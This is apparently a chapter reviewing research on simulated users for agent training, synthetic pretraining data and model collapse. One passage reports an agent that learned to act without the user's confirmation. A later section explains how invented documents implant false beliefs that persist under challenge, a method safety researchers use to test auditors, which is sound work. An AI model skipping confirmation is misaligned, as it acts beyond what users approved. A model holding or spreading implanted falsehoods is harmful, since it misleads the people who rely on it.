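A student model that imitates saved conversations cannot affect them, because the user's messages are already written. In reinforcement learning, the agent writes its own replies and the simulated user responds to each one, so the simulated user influences which situations the agent practises and which behaviours earn a reward.

An agent has no reason to learn to ask questions if the simulated user discloses information too early. And if a simulated Marta approves every proposal, the brake supplier's agent gains nothing by waiting for her approval.

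*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent trained on shop tasks with a cooperative simulated user became more likely to act without confirmation. In tests that hid the user's "yes" from the agent, it asked again 74% of the time and went ahead anyway 18% of the time before training. After training, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward depended only on the final database, so skipping the confirmation did not lower the reward as long as the user would have agreed.

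### How the agent learns from repeated attempts

The experiments in this section use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and a program compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and four of eight attempts succeed, the successful ones get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. A simulated user who is too easy to satisfy, or impossible to satisfy, therefore wastes training time.

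### The argument for realistic users

The claim that more realistic simulated users produce better agents depends on five premises:

1. Models prompted to play users behave differently from real people.
2. Agents learn habits that suit the users they train with.
3. Some of these habits work badly with real people.
4. More realistic simulated users reward habits that work better with real people.
5. The training method can pick out those habits from the conversations.

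There is good evidence that prompted models differ from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* calls the result an "easy mode" for agents.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) provides evidence that agents adapt to the particular simulated user they train with. It compares training with the same user model at a low temperature, which makes its replies predictable, and at a high temperature, which makes them more varied. The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards during training but did worse when other models played the user. Varied replies therefore helped, but they are not necessarily realistic.

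Developers have also begun to train agents with more difficult simulated users. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a progression from cooperative users to vague and emotional ones, with rewards that also become more complicated. Testing whether realism itself helps requires training the same agent with different users and comparing the results.

### Assistants judged by 283 people

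Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran this experiment with a general chat assistant. They trained copies of a small Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, changing only the simulated user. Two judge models received the user's goal, which the assistant did not, and scored each conversation from 0 to 10.

Four versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model simulated the users. The basic version followed a prompt to act like a person, save effort and make occasional mistakes. The second started each conversation with a real person's opening message. The third did the same, but with a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing. The fourth also started with real opening messages, but the researchers had fine-tuned it on what people wrote in about 269,000 ChatGPT conversations.

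The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. They chose the better reply each time, and the conversation continued from it.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic prompted user vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
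| Trained with fine-tuned user vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs. trained with basic prompted user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic prompted user raised the assistant's reward with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but produced no detectable improvement for people.

Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user as natural and attentive to context. One wrote that its text felt "more personal and natural". Participants tended to prefer another assistant when they wanted something short or in a strict format. The assistant trained with the prompted simulated user produced thorough, tidy drafts, but many participants found them stiff and full of bullet points. Some liked the untrained assistant's directness, though this assistant sometimes lost track of earlier details.

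Suh and colleagues compared all the versions on WildBench, a test built from real people's requests, in which judge models check each answer against a list of requirements. They also had the assistants talk to users they had not trained with.

| User in training | WildBench requirements met | Score with basic prompted user | Score with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 |
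| Basic prompted | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Prompted, real opening message | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Prompted, real opening message and varied manner | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

All the trained assistants score about the same with the basic prompted user, so a developer who tested only with that user would see no reason to prefer one. Their scores differ clearly with the fine-tuned user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user has an advantage in that comparison, but it also led by six points with a different user, fine-tuned on separate conversations with newer models.

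The human study does not show how much of the improvement came from realistic replies, because the fine-tuned user also started with real opening messages, while the basic prompted user wrote its own. On WildBench, giving the prompted user real openings accounted for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the two assistants. Participants never tried the assistants trained with the intermediate versions of the simulated user, so real openings may also explain part of the difference in their preferences.

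The benefit also depends on the task. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the one trained with the basic prompted user by 12.9 points in creative writing, but the two did not differ significantly in maths or coding. The human study covered only writing, where the advantage was largest.

Fine-tuned simulated users were more useful for training when they were built on a larger model. Models trained with a 7-billion-parameter simulated user met 60.7% of WildBench requirements, compared with 64.8% for those trained with a 32-billion-parameter one. When the simulated user was prompted instead of fine-tuned, using larger and newer models brought no significant gain.

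A fine-tuned simulated user may react unrealistically to replies unlike those it was trained on. This one learned how people respond to ChatGPT, but the assistant's replies change during training and may become unlike anything in the original conversations. The assistant could then learn to exploit the user's unrealistic reactions. Suh and colleagues suggest simulating only a few turns, starting from points in real conversations, or collecting new human conversations and retraining the user from time to time.

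### MIMESIS and its difficult customers

Phan and colleagues, at Meta, applied a similar idea to agents that use tools. Their simulated user, MIMESIS, builds on a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights, which they trained in three stages:

1. The model learned to predict what people would write next, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations.
2. It then trained on 2,155 conversations in which people had explained why they sent each message and how they reacted to the assistant's answers. From these explanations, it learned to write a private thought before each message. The agent sees only the message.
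3. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning on 24 tasks, one of which rewarded difficult behaviour in customer-service scenarios.

To find realistic kinds of difficult behaviour, the researchers had GPT-5.6 search the 2,155 conversations and sort the examples into 13 categories.

| Behaviour | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Hidden criteria | Judges the answer by a standard they never stated |
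| Moving goalposts | Adds requirements after the agent has made progress |
| Not clarifying | Ignores a question or answers only part of it |
| Persisting | Keeps asking for something the agent has explained is impossible |
| Blaming | Leaves out a detail, then faults the agent for not guessing it |
| Switching | Changes to another goal before finishing the first |
| Stacking constraints | Adds restrictions that rule out the proposed solution |
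| False premise | Presents a wrong or unsupported claim as fact |
| Impatience | Demands speed or complains without explaining what is wrong |
| Abandoning | Leaves before the problem is solved |
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts an earlier statement without noticing |
| Overloading | Packs many requests into one message |
| Belittling | Uses insulting or entitled language |

During training, a judge model scored whether the assigned behaviour appeared (e), whether it came at a suitable moment (p), whether the conversation was natural (n) and whether it fitted the facts of the case (c):

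reward = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

The model received half the reward if it announced that it was a frustrated customer instead of acting like one. A third of the scenarios assigned no difficult behaviour, so the model also learned to cooperate. Adding this task to training raised MIMESIS's score on a five-part version of the User-Sim Index from 73.9 to 80.2.

Phan and colleagues also measured how the choice of simulated user affects the difficulty of τ-bench. They report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but 82.4% to 84.4% when Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user. With the simulated users trained for the role, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with real people.

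The size of this gap is uncertain because the human figure, 63.6%, is identical to the one in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, where the agent was the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused those conversations, part of the gap comes from a better agent rather than easier users, and a simulated user that matched the 63.6% would be harder for GPT-5.5 than real people are. The earlier study avoided this problem by using the same agent throughout, and it also found that most general-purpose models were too easy as users.

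### Agents trained with MIMESIS

The researchers then trained two Qwen3-8B agents in five environments, one with GPT-5.5 as the user and the other with MIMESIS. They tested both agents in these and three new environments, with nine other models as the user. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher overall with each of the nine, by 1.46 to 4.55 points. On average, the untrained agent scored about 18.5, the one trained with GPT-5.5 scored 26.1 and the one trained with MIMESIS scored 29.5.

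This shows that the agent did more than adapt to MIMESIS. But all nine test users were simulated, so the result does not show that the agent would serve real people better. Suh and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to think it would, because the assistant that did best with unfamiliar simulated users also did best with people. However, one study of chat assistants is weak evidence about agents that change orders.

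The gains were also uneven. Averaging the detailed results over the nine users gives an increase from 6.3 to 20.5 in an environment called FunctionGym, but only from 14.1 to 15.6 on the τ-bench tasks, which are the closest to the brake supplier's work. On those tasks, the agent trained with MIMESIS did better with five users, equally well with two and worse with two.

MIMESIS can also exaggerate a customer's traits. In one shop task, the customer wants to exchange a desk lamp and dislikes sharing personal information. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. The customer simulated by MIMESIS kept refusing to identify itself and asked for a transfer. If a simulated Marta did this in every attempt, the supplier's agent could never complete the task, and GRPO would have no successful attempts to learn from.

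Phan and colleagues improved the agent further by changing the training method. After each conversation, a coaching model reads the simulated user's private thoughts and next messages, and writes notes on how the agent's replies could have been better. A copy of the agent that can see a note then scores the words of the original reply, and training gives more weight to words that the note makes more probable. The agent does not need the notes or the thoughts after training. With MIMESIS still playing the user, the new method raised the average score from 29.5 to 31.1.

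### Users whose messages arrive incomplete

Bao and colleagues made simulated users harder for the agent to understand without changing how the users behave. They split each user reply into sentences and replaced each sentence with "[inaudible]" at a fixed probability, usually 20% or 40%. They never masked the opening message. The simulated user's context still contained its full messages, so it didn't show which sentences the agent had missed.

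For example, a customer might ask to return a water bottle, give the order number and request a refund to the original card. If the sentence with the order number is masked, the agent has to ask for the number or find it another way.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with standard GRPO and tested them with both complete and masked messages. These are the success rates of the 4-billion-weight model on τ²-Bench's shop tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of tasks that involve booking restaurants, hotels and trains:

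| Messages in training | Shop, complete | Shop, 40% masked | Booking, complete | Booking, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with masked messages did not reliably improve performance on masked messages, even when the training mixed different levels of masking or increased it gradually. Some versions scored up to three points higher on the booking tasks, but three training runs with identical settings differed by as much as 6.1 points.

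When a prompt warned the agent that messages might be incomplete, it asked questions five times as often after a masked message, but its success rate on the booking tasks hardly changed. Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent fails to identify which requirement of the task is still unresolved.

### Comparing replies in the same situation

Bao and colleagues address a weakness of standard GRPO, which gives every reply in a conversation the same advantage. If an agent looks up the right order, confirms the quantity and then guesses the delivery date, the failure counts equally against all three steps.

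The state-grouped policy optimisation (STAGPO) method has the agent write a hidden note before each action. The note lists what the task requires, what is missing and what the latest tool calls returned. A program reduces the note to a short label that records which details are known, but not their values. If at least three of the eight attempts at a task reach a point with the same label, the program compares what the agent did next in those attempts.

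Suppose the supplier's agent makes eight attempts to split Marta's order, and four succeed. Three attempts reach a point where the agent has the order and the quantity but not the date. In two of them it asks for the date and succeeds, after four more turns in one and six in the other. In the third it guesses and fails. STAGPO reduces the value of a success by 5% for each remaining turn, so the three outcomes have values of 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74 and 0, which average 0.52. STAGPO subtracts this average from each value, divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards (0.5), and adds the result to the standard advantage.

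| Next action | GRPO advantage | Added by STAGPO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, succeeds in 4 turns | +1 | +0.60 | +1.60 |
| Asks, succeeds in 6 turns | +1 | +0.44 | +1.44 |
| Guesses, fails | −1 | −1.03 | −2.03 |

The guess now counts more heavily against the agent than the sensible steps before it. The notes don't have to be accurate for this to work, as long as the agent writes the same kind of note in the same kind of situation.

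On the booking tasks with 40% masking, STAGPO reached 76.8% with the 2-billion-weight model and 81.5% with the 4-billion-weight model, compared with 72.0% and 74.8% for the GRPO versions in the main comparison. But STAGPO began with a short round of fine-tuning on 33 of the model's own conversations, and those GRPO versions did not. The paper's appendix allows a fairer comparison, in which every version starts with the same fine-tuning. All these success rates are for booking tasks with 40% masking:

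| Method | Messages in training | 2 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Complete | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| GRPO | 40% masked | 62.5% | 77.2% |
| STAGPO | Complete | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| STAGPO | 40% masked | 76.8% | 81.5% |

Training on masked messages lowered success with GRPO but raised it with STAGPO, although only slightly for the larger model. Much of the smaller model's improvement came from STAGPO itself, since it also beat GRPO when both trained on complete messages. Each figure comes from one to three training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. On the shop tasks, with the same initial fine-tuning, STAGPO beat GRPO by only one point with the smaller model and about five with the larger.

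Having the agent write notes alone was not enough. The smaller model reached only 60.1% on the masked booking tasks when training did not use its notes to group replies.

### Realistic conduct and missing information

Bao and colleagues' results don't contradict Suh and colleagues', because the two teams changed different things. A user fine-tuned on human messages reacts differently to each answer, so the assistant can learn which answers lead to a better conversation. Masking removes information at random but leaves the user cooperative, which makes the task harder without making the user's behavior more realistic. Bao and colleagues' results therefore count against the idea that harder users always produce better agents, but not against the claim about realism.

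Masking also makes it harder to learn from the final reward. An attempt may fail because the agent never received a date, even if most of its replies were good. STAGPO partly corrects for this by comparing replies made with the same details missing. Suh and colleagues gave one score to each whole conversation and still obtained a better assistant, so standard GRPO can benefit from simulated users that behave realistically. The tasks also differ, since a writing assistant can improve its style without recovering a missing order number.

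Real customers both react in unexpected ways and leave out details, usually without an "[inaudible]" marker to alert the agent. None of these experiments tested a trained tool-using agent with real people, so the benefit for customer service remains unproven. To test this, the brake supplier could train two copies of its agent in the same way, one with a prompted Marta and one with a Marta fine-tuned on the company's chat records, and randomly assign real customers to them. Suh and colleagues collected at least 450 choices for each pair of assistants and still had a margin of error of about four points, so a small improvement would take many conversations to detect.

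## Training on generated documents, and whether they add information

Simulated colleagues produce emails, tickets and reports as well as conversations. A developer can train a model directly on these documents by teaching it to continue the text. Most of the evidence on this method comes from *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training. Good human writing for this stage is running short, so developers increasingly add generated documents. One objection is that these documents add no information, because a model can only write down what it has already learned.

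### The no-new-information argument

The objection has three steps:

1. A generator's output depends only on its training data, its prompt and random draws.
2. Processing data cannot add information about the world.
3. A model trained on the output therefore learns nothing new about the world.

The claim about processing has a mathematical form, the data processing inequality. It uses mutual information, written I(X; D), which measures in bits how much knowing D reduces uncertainty about X. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to training. X is the part of the world that matters, D is the available data and Z is the trained model. If the model depends on the world only through the data, then:

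I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

Suppose order 1182, for brake sets, is equally likely to arrive on any of four days, so learning the day provides 2 bits of information. A generator that has never seen the carrier's notice can write a thousand emails that each give a delivery date. A model trained on all of them gains 0 bits about when the order will arrive, because the differences between the emails come from random draws that are unrelated to the actual delivery.

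*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result in statistics, that a synthetic sample cannot contribute more Fisher information than the real sample behind it. Fisher information determines how precisely one can estimate an unknown quantity from a sample. If 30 of 50 real customers would accept a price rise, the margin of error on that 60% is about 14 percentage points. A company that generated 5,000 customers from those 50 and treated them as real would calculate a margin of 1.4 points, but the extra precision would be false.

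Both theorems are sound, but they don't by themselves show that a student learns nothing *new*. That conclusion also assumes that the student already has everything in the generator's training data and prompt, that it can work out everything its own data implies, and that nothing else influences which texts enter the training set. Each of these assumptions can fail in practice.

### Where the argument fails

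If the prompt includes the carrier's notice, the generated emails can contain both bits. The date already existed in the notice, but it is new information for a student that was not trained on that notice. A stronger teacher can also supply new information without any document in the prompt, because it learned from text that was not in the student's training data.

A verifier can add information by selecting. Suppose a program with access to the real delivery records rejects every email that gives the wrong date. Li and colleagues call such an outside signal S, and the limit becomes:

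I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The last term is the information the signal adds to the data. With four possible days, checking one guessed date provides 0.81 bits on average, so a few checks are enough to find the right day.

The signal has to remain independent of the model being trained. Li and colleagues had a judge model infer the standards for a good reply from the conversation, then repeatedly trained it on its own earlier verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round and eventually rejected nearly everything. The researchers recommend keeping the judge fixed, which prevents this drift. However, a frozen copy of the generator has no delivery records either, so it cannot supply a date that the generator lacks.

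Computation is a different kind of exception. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the inequality is misleading because it assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its weights contain megabytes of strategy that no one could get just by reading the rules, but classical theory counts none of this as new information because the rules already determine everything about the game. Computation also seems a better explanation for some successes that Li and colleagues attribute to outside signals, such as training with a proof checker. The checker only applies fixed rules, which the generator may already know.

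Finzi and colleagues define *epiplexity* as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. To show that computation can create it, they used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. One rule produced a simple pattern that the model learned almost at once. Another produced output that looked random, and the model made no progress. On the third, the model kept improving and acquired far more structure, although all three rules took the same amount of computation to run.

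Generated text can vary in the same way. Suppose the bicycle maker has a thousand delivery records, none of which states that brake orders due on a Monday usually arrive on Thursday. A generated report that states this pattern adds no information in the classical sense, but a student can learn from one sentence what it might never have extracted from the records. A report that restates the records in random order would be useless. Epiplexity does not distinguish useful from useless structure either, since it measures how much a model can learn, not whether what it learns helps with a given task.

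### Rephrasing and free generation

In *rephrasing*, the generator rewrites an existing document, for instance as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. It might rewrite Tomasz's ticket as "When will order 1182 arrive? On 6 March". In *free generation*, it receives only a topic or some keywords and has to take the facts from its own weights. If it writes a textbook chapter on late deliveries this way, any figures come from the model.

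Rephrasing a document can introduce factual errors. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, had a model with a billion weights rewrite web documents as questions and answers and in similar formats. Only 34.8% of the results were faithful to the source, and 57.0% contained a wrong or unsupported answer. Reinforcement learning with a reward for faithfulness raised the faithful share to 96.1%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the same judge supplied the reward and measured the result. In a separate check, the share of outputs whose names mostly matched the source rose only from 62% to 76%.

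### A thousand models trained on mixtures

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. The real text was unfiltered web pages. A 7-billion-weight model rephrased some of these pages in clear, encyclopedia-like English and others as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters on topics taken from the web. The researchers measured loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to real text it has not seen.

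| Generated text | Used alone, compared with web text | Best share when mixed with web text |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased in clear English | No better | About 30% |
| Rephrased as questions and answers | No better | About 50% in small runs, falling towards 30% |
| Textbooks | Clearly worse | Often under 5% in small runs, higher in large ones |

Mixing generated text with web text worked much better than using generated text alone. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. The 30% figure for the share of generated text is approximate because the detailed search tried no shares between 20% and 50%, although separate runs with 33% also did well.

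Kang and colleagues found no sign that rephrased text degraded the models. Generated textbooks did raise the loss, especially in small runs. The researchers connect this with model collapse, in which models lose rare cases and then quality over repeated rounds of training on model output. But their experiment had only one round, and a mixture with 33% textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens. Textbooks also differ in style from most of the test text, which would raise the loss even without model collapse.

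Larger generators did not reliably help. The researchers had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rephrase the same pages, then trained a 1-billion-parameter student on each version. The 8-billion model's text was better than the 3-billion model's. The 70-billion model's text was no better than the 8-billion model's in question-and-answer form, and worse in clear English. If rephrasing worked mainly by passing on the generator's knowledge, the largest model should have had an advantage. However, this comparison used only 5 billion tokens and no more than 20% rephrased text.

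### BeyondWeb and Trinity

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reached similar conclusions in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), which introduces its rephrasing system, BeyondWeb. In a series of experiments, the company trained models with a billion weights on 10 billion tokens of high-quality web text and 10 billion tokens of something else. These are the average scores on 14 tests:

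| Second half of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| Low-quality web text | 45.6% |
| Summaries of the high-quality text | 46.7% |
| Cosmopedia, a freely generated collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories | 47.1% |
| Low-quality web text, rephrased | 48.6% |
| The same high-quality text, rephrased | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Rephrasing the low-quality pages raised the score by three points, although the underlying pages were the same. Rephrasing text already in the training data worked even better, so presentation mattered more than new facts. Plain summaries almost matched Cosmopedia, which suggests that much of the benefit of freely generated textbooks comes from packing more content into each token. The company also found little further gain from generators with more than 3 billion weights.

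These experiments do not rule out the stronger-teacher explanation. In another test, DatologyAI had a model continue web documents that had been cut in half, and training on the result worked as well as training on the full originals. The company points out that the generating model had been trained on far more than the 20 billion tokens used in the experiment and may have added knowledge of its own.

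Developers now use rephrasing on a large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens that DatologyAI generated for the Trinity models by selecting good documents and rewriting them in many ways: about 6.5 trillion of web text, a trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code. If all of them went into the 20-trillion-token mixture prepared for the largest model, they would make up about 40% of it. That model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion weights and trained on 17 trillion tokens of the mixture. This shows that rephrasing is practical for large models, but without a version trained on natural text alone, we cannot tell how much the generated text helped.

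### When real documents run out

The simplest way to keep training after using all the available text is to repeat it, but the gains soon shrink. Yu and Xiong developed SynPro to get more out of the same documents. It uses a generator model to rephrase and reformat them, trains a student model until it stops improving, then retrains the generator to produce text that the student has yet to learn.

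The SynPro paper measures the benefit in *effective tokens*, the amount of fresh real text that would give the same test score. For a model with 400 million weights and 0.8 billion real tokens, repeating the text was worth 6.6 billion fresh tokens, while SynPro was worth 34.1 billion, 5.2 times as much. That ratio was 3.7 for a model with 1.1 billion weights and 3.4 for one with 2 billion. With SynPro, these two larger models scored slightly higher than models trained on the same total number of fresh tokens.

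Yu and Xiong describe this as learning more from the documents without external information. The documents do supply the facts, but the method also draws on outside information. The generator had already learned from a much larger body of text, and a Gemini model labelled the examples used to train the judge to assess faithfulness. The system also rewards text that becomes easier to predict after the student has trained on FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. This reward may favour text that resembles the final tests, which would help explain how rewritten documents could beat fresh ones.

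In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues report the experiment that comes closest to testing the no-new-information argument. They trained a rewriter once on 5 billion tokens of web text, then trained a student model of the same size on those tokens and the rewriter's versions of them. The only outside text was 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, which they used to teach the rewriter to follow instructions. These documents totaled 7 million tokens, or 0.14% of the original collection.

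The best mixture of real text and rewrites beat the best result from real text alone at every model size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion weights. The rewriter could add almost no information that was missing from the student model's own data, so most of the gain must come from presenting the same content in other forms. For the largest student, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as the computing budget grew from 3 passes over the data to 24. On question-answering tests, though, repeating the original text was still better for budgets of up to 6 passes.

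Roberts and colleagues also studied the case in which real text is plentiful but computing power is limited. Their scaling law predicts a model's loss from its number of weights N, its training tokens D, the share of rewrites R and the supply of real tokens T:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The first two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, which depends on the share of rewrites, and F is a penalty for repeating real text. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Rewriting also uses computation, so for a rewriter with M weights the total cost is:

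cost = 6ND + 4MRD

This explains why the best share of rewrites depends on the computing budget. With a 1.7-billion-weight rewriter and 32% rewrites, rewriting takes about 78% of the computation for a student with 0.1 billion weights, but less than 2% for one with 22 billion. The estimated best share for general text rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% at 10²² operations. The researchers then trained 22-billion-weight models with 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewrites, and the model with 32% performed best.

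That model predicted text better than its own rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training computation. A model can therefore outperform the one that generated its training data, though what the generator knows can still matter. For maths and code, the best share rose to 100%, which Roberts and colleagues attribute to the rewriter having learned from better maths and code than the web text contained. The 32% for general text is close to Kang and colleagues' 30%, but the maths and code results show that neither figure applies to every kind of text.

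### Implanting a fact with invented documents

The methods above try to teach true things, whereas synthetic document fine-tuning uses generated documents to teach a model a claim the developer has chosen, usually a false one. Safety researchers use it, for example, to give models known false beliefs and check whether auditors can find them.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make such a set. The developer writes several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true, with background and consequences. A model then lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for specific documents of each type, then writes and revises them. For each fact, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts. Each invented document started with a tag. Without the tag and the web texts,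 the model tended to mention the fact in answers to unrelated questions.

One set of generated documents gave the normal temperature for baking cakes as 450°F instead of 350°F. The model trained on them used the false temperature in code for a smart oven, and it also affected the model's estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Across the 24 facts in the study, most false beliefs persisted after a warning that the model had just learned something false, and after four rounds of debate with another model. Longer reasoning made little difference. A false statement in the prompt also influenced the model's answers, but the model often abandoned it when challenged.

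The main limit on implanting a false fact was its plausibility. A model trained on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The easiest facts to implant were plausible events set after the model's training data ended, because nothing the model had learned contradicted them. The researchers looked for a pattern in a smaller model's internal activity that would separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, but this failed for all of these plausible later events.

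Training on invented documents can also make models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a non-existent river. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found this in models trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. As an alternative, they trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt. With 10,000 training facts, the model acted on new false facts in 86% of simple tests without mentioning the prompt, up from 9% before training. But when challenged, it gave up these facts more easily than models trained on a single fact did.

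### Errors that recur across a simulated company

A simulated company can produce the same kind of training set by accident if its agents hallucinate consistently. The repeated details are usually plausible, and a model has no earlier knowledge of an invented company, so they resemble the facts that are easiest to implant. A simulated office also naturally repeats its errors in emails, tickets and reports, and this variety makes the problem worse. Slocum and colleagues found that diverse documents implanted a fact more deeply than paraphrases of a single description.

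Five documents that give the same invented cause for one breakdown are probably too few to have much effect, since the experiments used thousands per fact. A mistake in the simulation's rules, such as a wrong formula for customer credits, is more dangerous because every invoice and support reply will repeat it. A model fine-tuned on these documents may apply the formula to real customers and defend it when they object.

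Scattered errors do less damage because, as Li, Sun and Deng point out, random errors in a training signal tend to cancel out, while systematic ones accumulate. If the bicycle maker's documents contain many different wrong dates, training won't reinforce any of them much. Before training, the company could therefore list the most frequent claims in the documents and check those first against its real contracts and the simulation's record. It could also run several simulations with different staff, products and incidents, so that fewer invented details appear in all of them.

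## Model collapse under repeated training on generated data

If a developer trains one model on a simulated company's documents, and then trains the next on documents the first model wrote, the second model learns the first one's mistakes, misses whatever it left out, and adds errors of its own. *Model collapse* is the loss of rare cases, and then of quality, over several rounds of this training.

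### What researchers mean by collapse

Researchers use the name for at least three problems:

- *Lost rare cases.* The model stops producing unusual items, though it may still do well on average.
- *Rising error.* The model gets worse at predicting real data from one round to the next.
- *Slower gains from more data.* The model improves less as its training set grows than it would with real data, or stops improving altogether. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, study collapse in this sense, as a change in the scaling laws that relate performance to the amount of data.

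If the brake supplier retrains its chat agent on the agent's own conversations, the agent might no longer recognize the few customer reports of counterfeit parts. Its success rate could still be 84%, so the overall error rate would not reveal the loss.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse, some of them conflicting, in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the same graph was evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

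### How a rare complaint disappears

Suppose 1% of the supplier's customers complain about counterfeit parts, and a model reproduces this share exactly. If the supplier samples 100 conversations from the model, the probability that none contains the complaint is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the next model learns only from this sample, it assigns the complaint zero probability, and no later model in the chain can recover it.

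A complaint that survives the first round can still disappear in a later one. It might make up 1%, 2% or 3% of the sample, and the next model reproduces that share instead of the original one. The average share across many such chains of models stays at 1%, but the probability that a particular chain has lost the complaint rises to about 53% after two rounds. If the process continues indefinitely, only one kind of conversation will be left. The chance that a given kind is the one left equals its original share, so the counterfeit complaint has a 99% chance of disappearing.

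Larger samples slow the loss. The supplier would need 459 conversations to bring the risk of missing the complaint in one round below 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the expected number of rounds before only one kind of item remains is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the original data's entropy, a measure of variety. For the text on the public web, they estimate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse, but rare cases disappear much sooner.

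A real language model does more than copy the proportions in its latest training set. It may have learned about counterfeit parts in pretraining, so the complaint could return. It can also introduce errors even when the sample represents the original data perfectly. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fitting one bell curve to data with two separate peaks, which causes errors however large the sample is. The training procedure can add errors by favouring some patterns over others.

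### How a distribution narrows

The same loss affects continuous quantities, such as how long customers will wait for a reply. Suppose these times follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with variance σ². A program draws n values from it and fits a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance v is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean.

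The average squared distance from the *true* mean would be σ². But the sample's own mean is always at least as close to its values, by this measure, as the true mean is. The difference is the squared distance between the two means, which averages σ²/n. The expected value of the fitted variance is therefore:

E[v] = σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n) σ²

After t rounds, the average variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ². With n = 100 values per round, it falls by 1% each round, and 37% is left after 100 rounds. If waiting times originally averaged 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 4, the standard deviation would then be about 2.4. The share of customers willing to wait at least 18 minutes would fall from 1 in 44 to about 1 in 2,000, assuming the mean had not moved.

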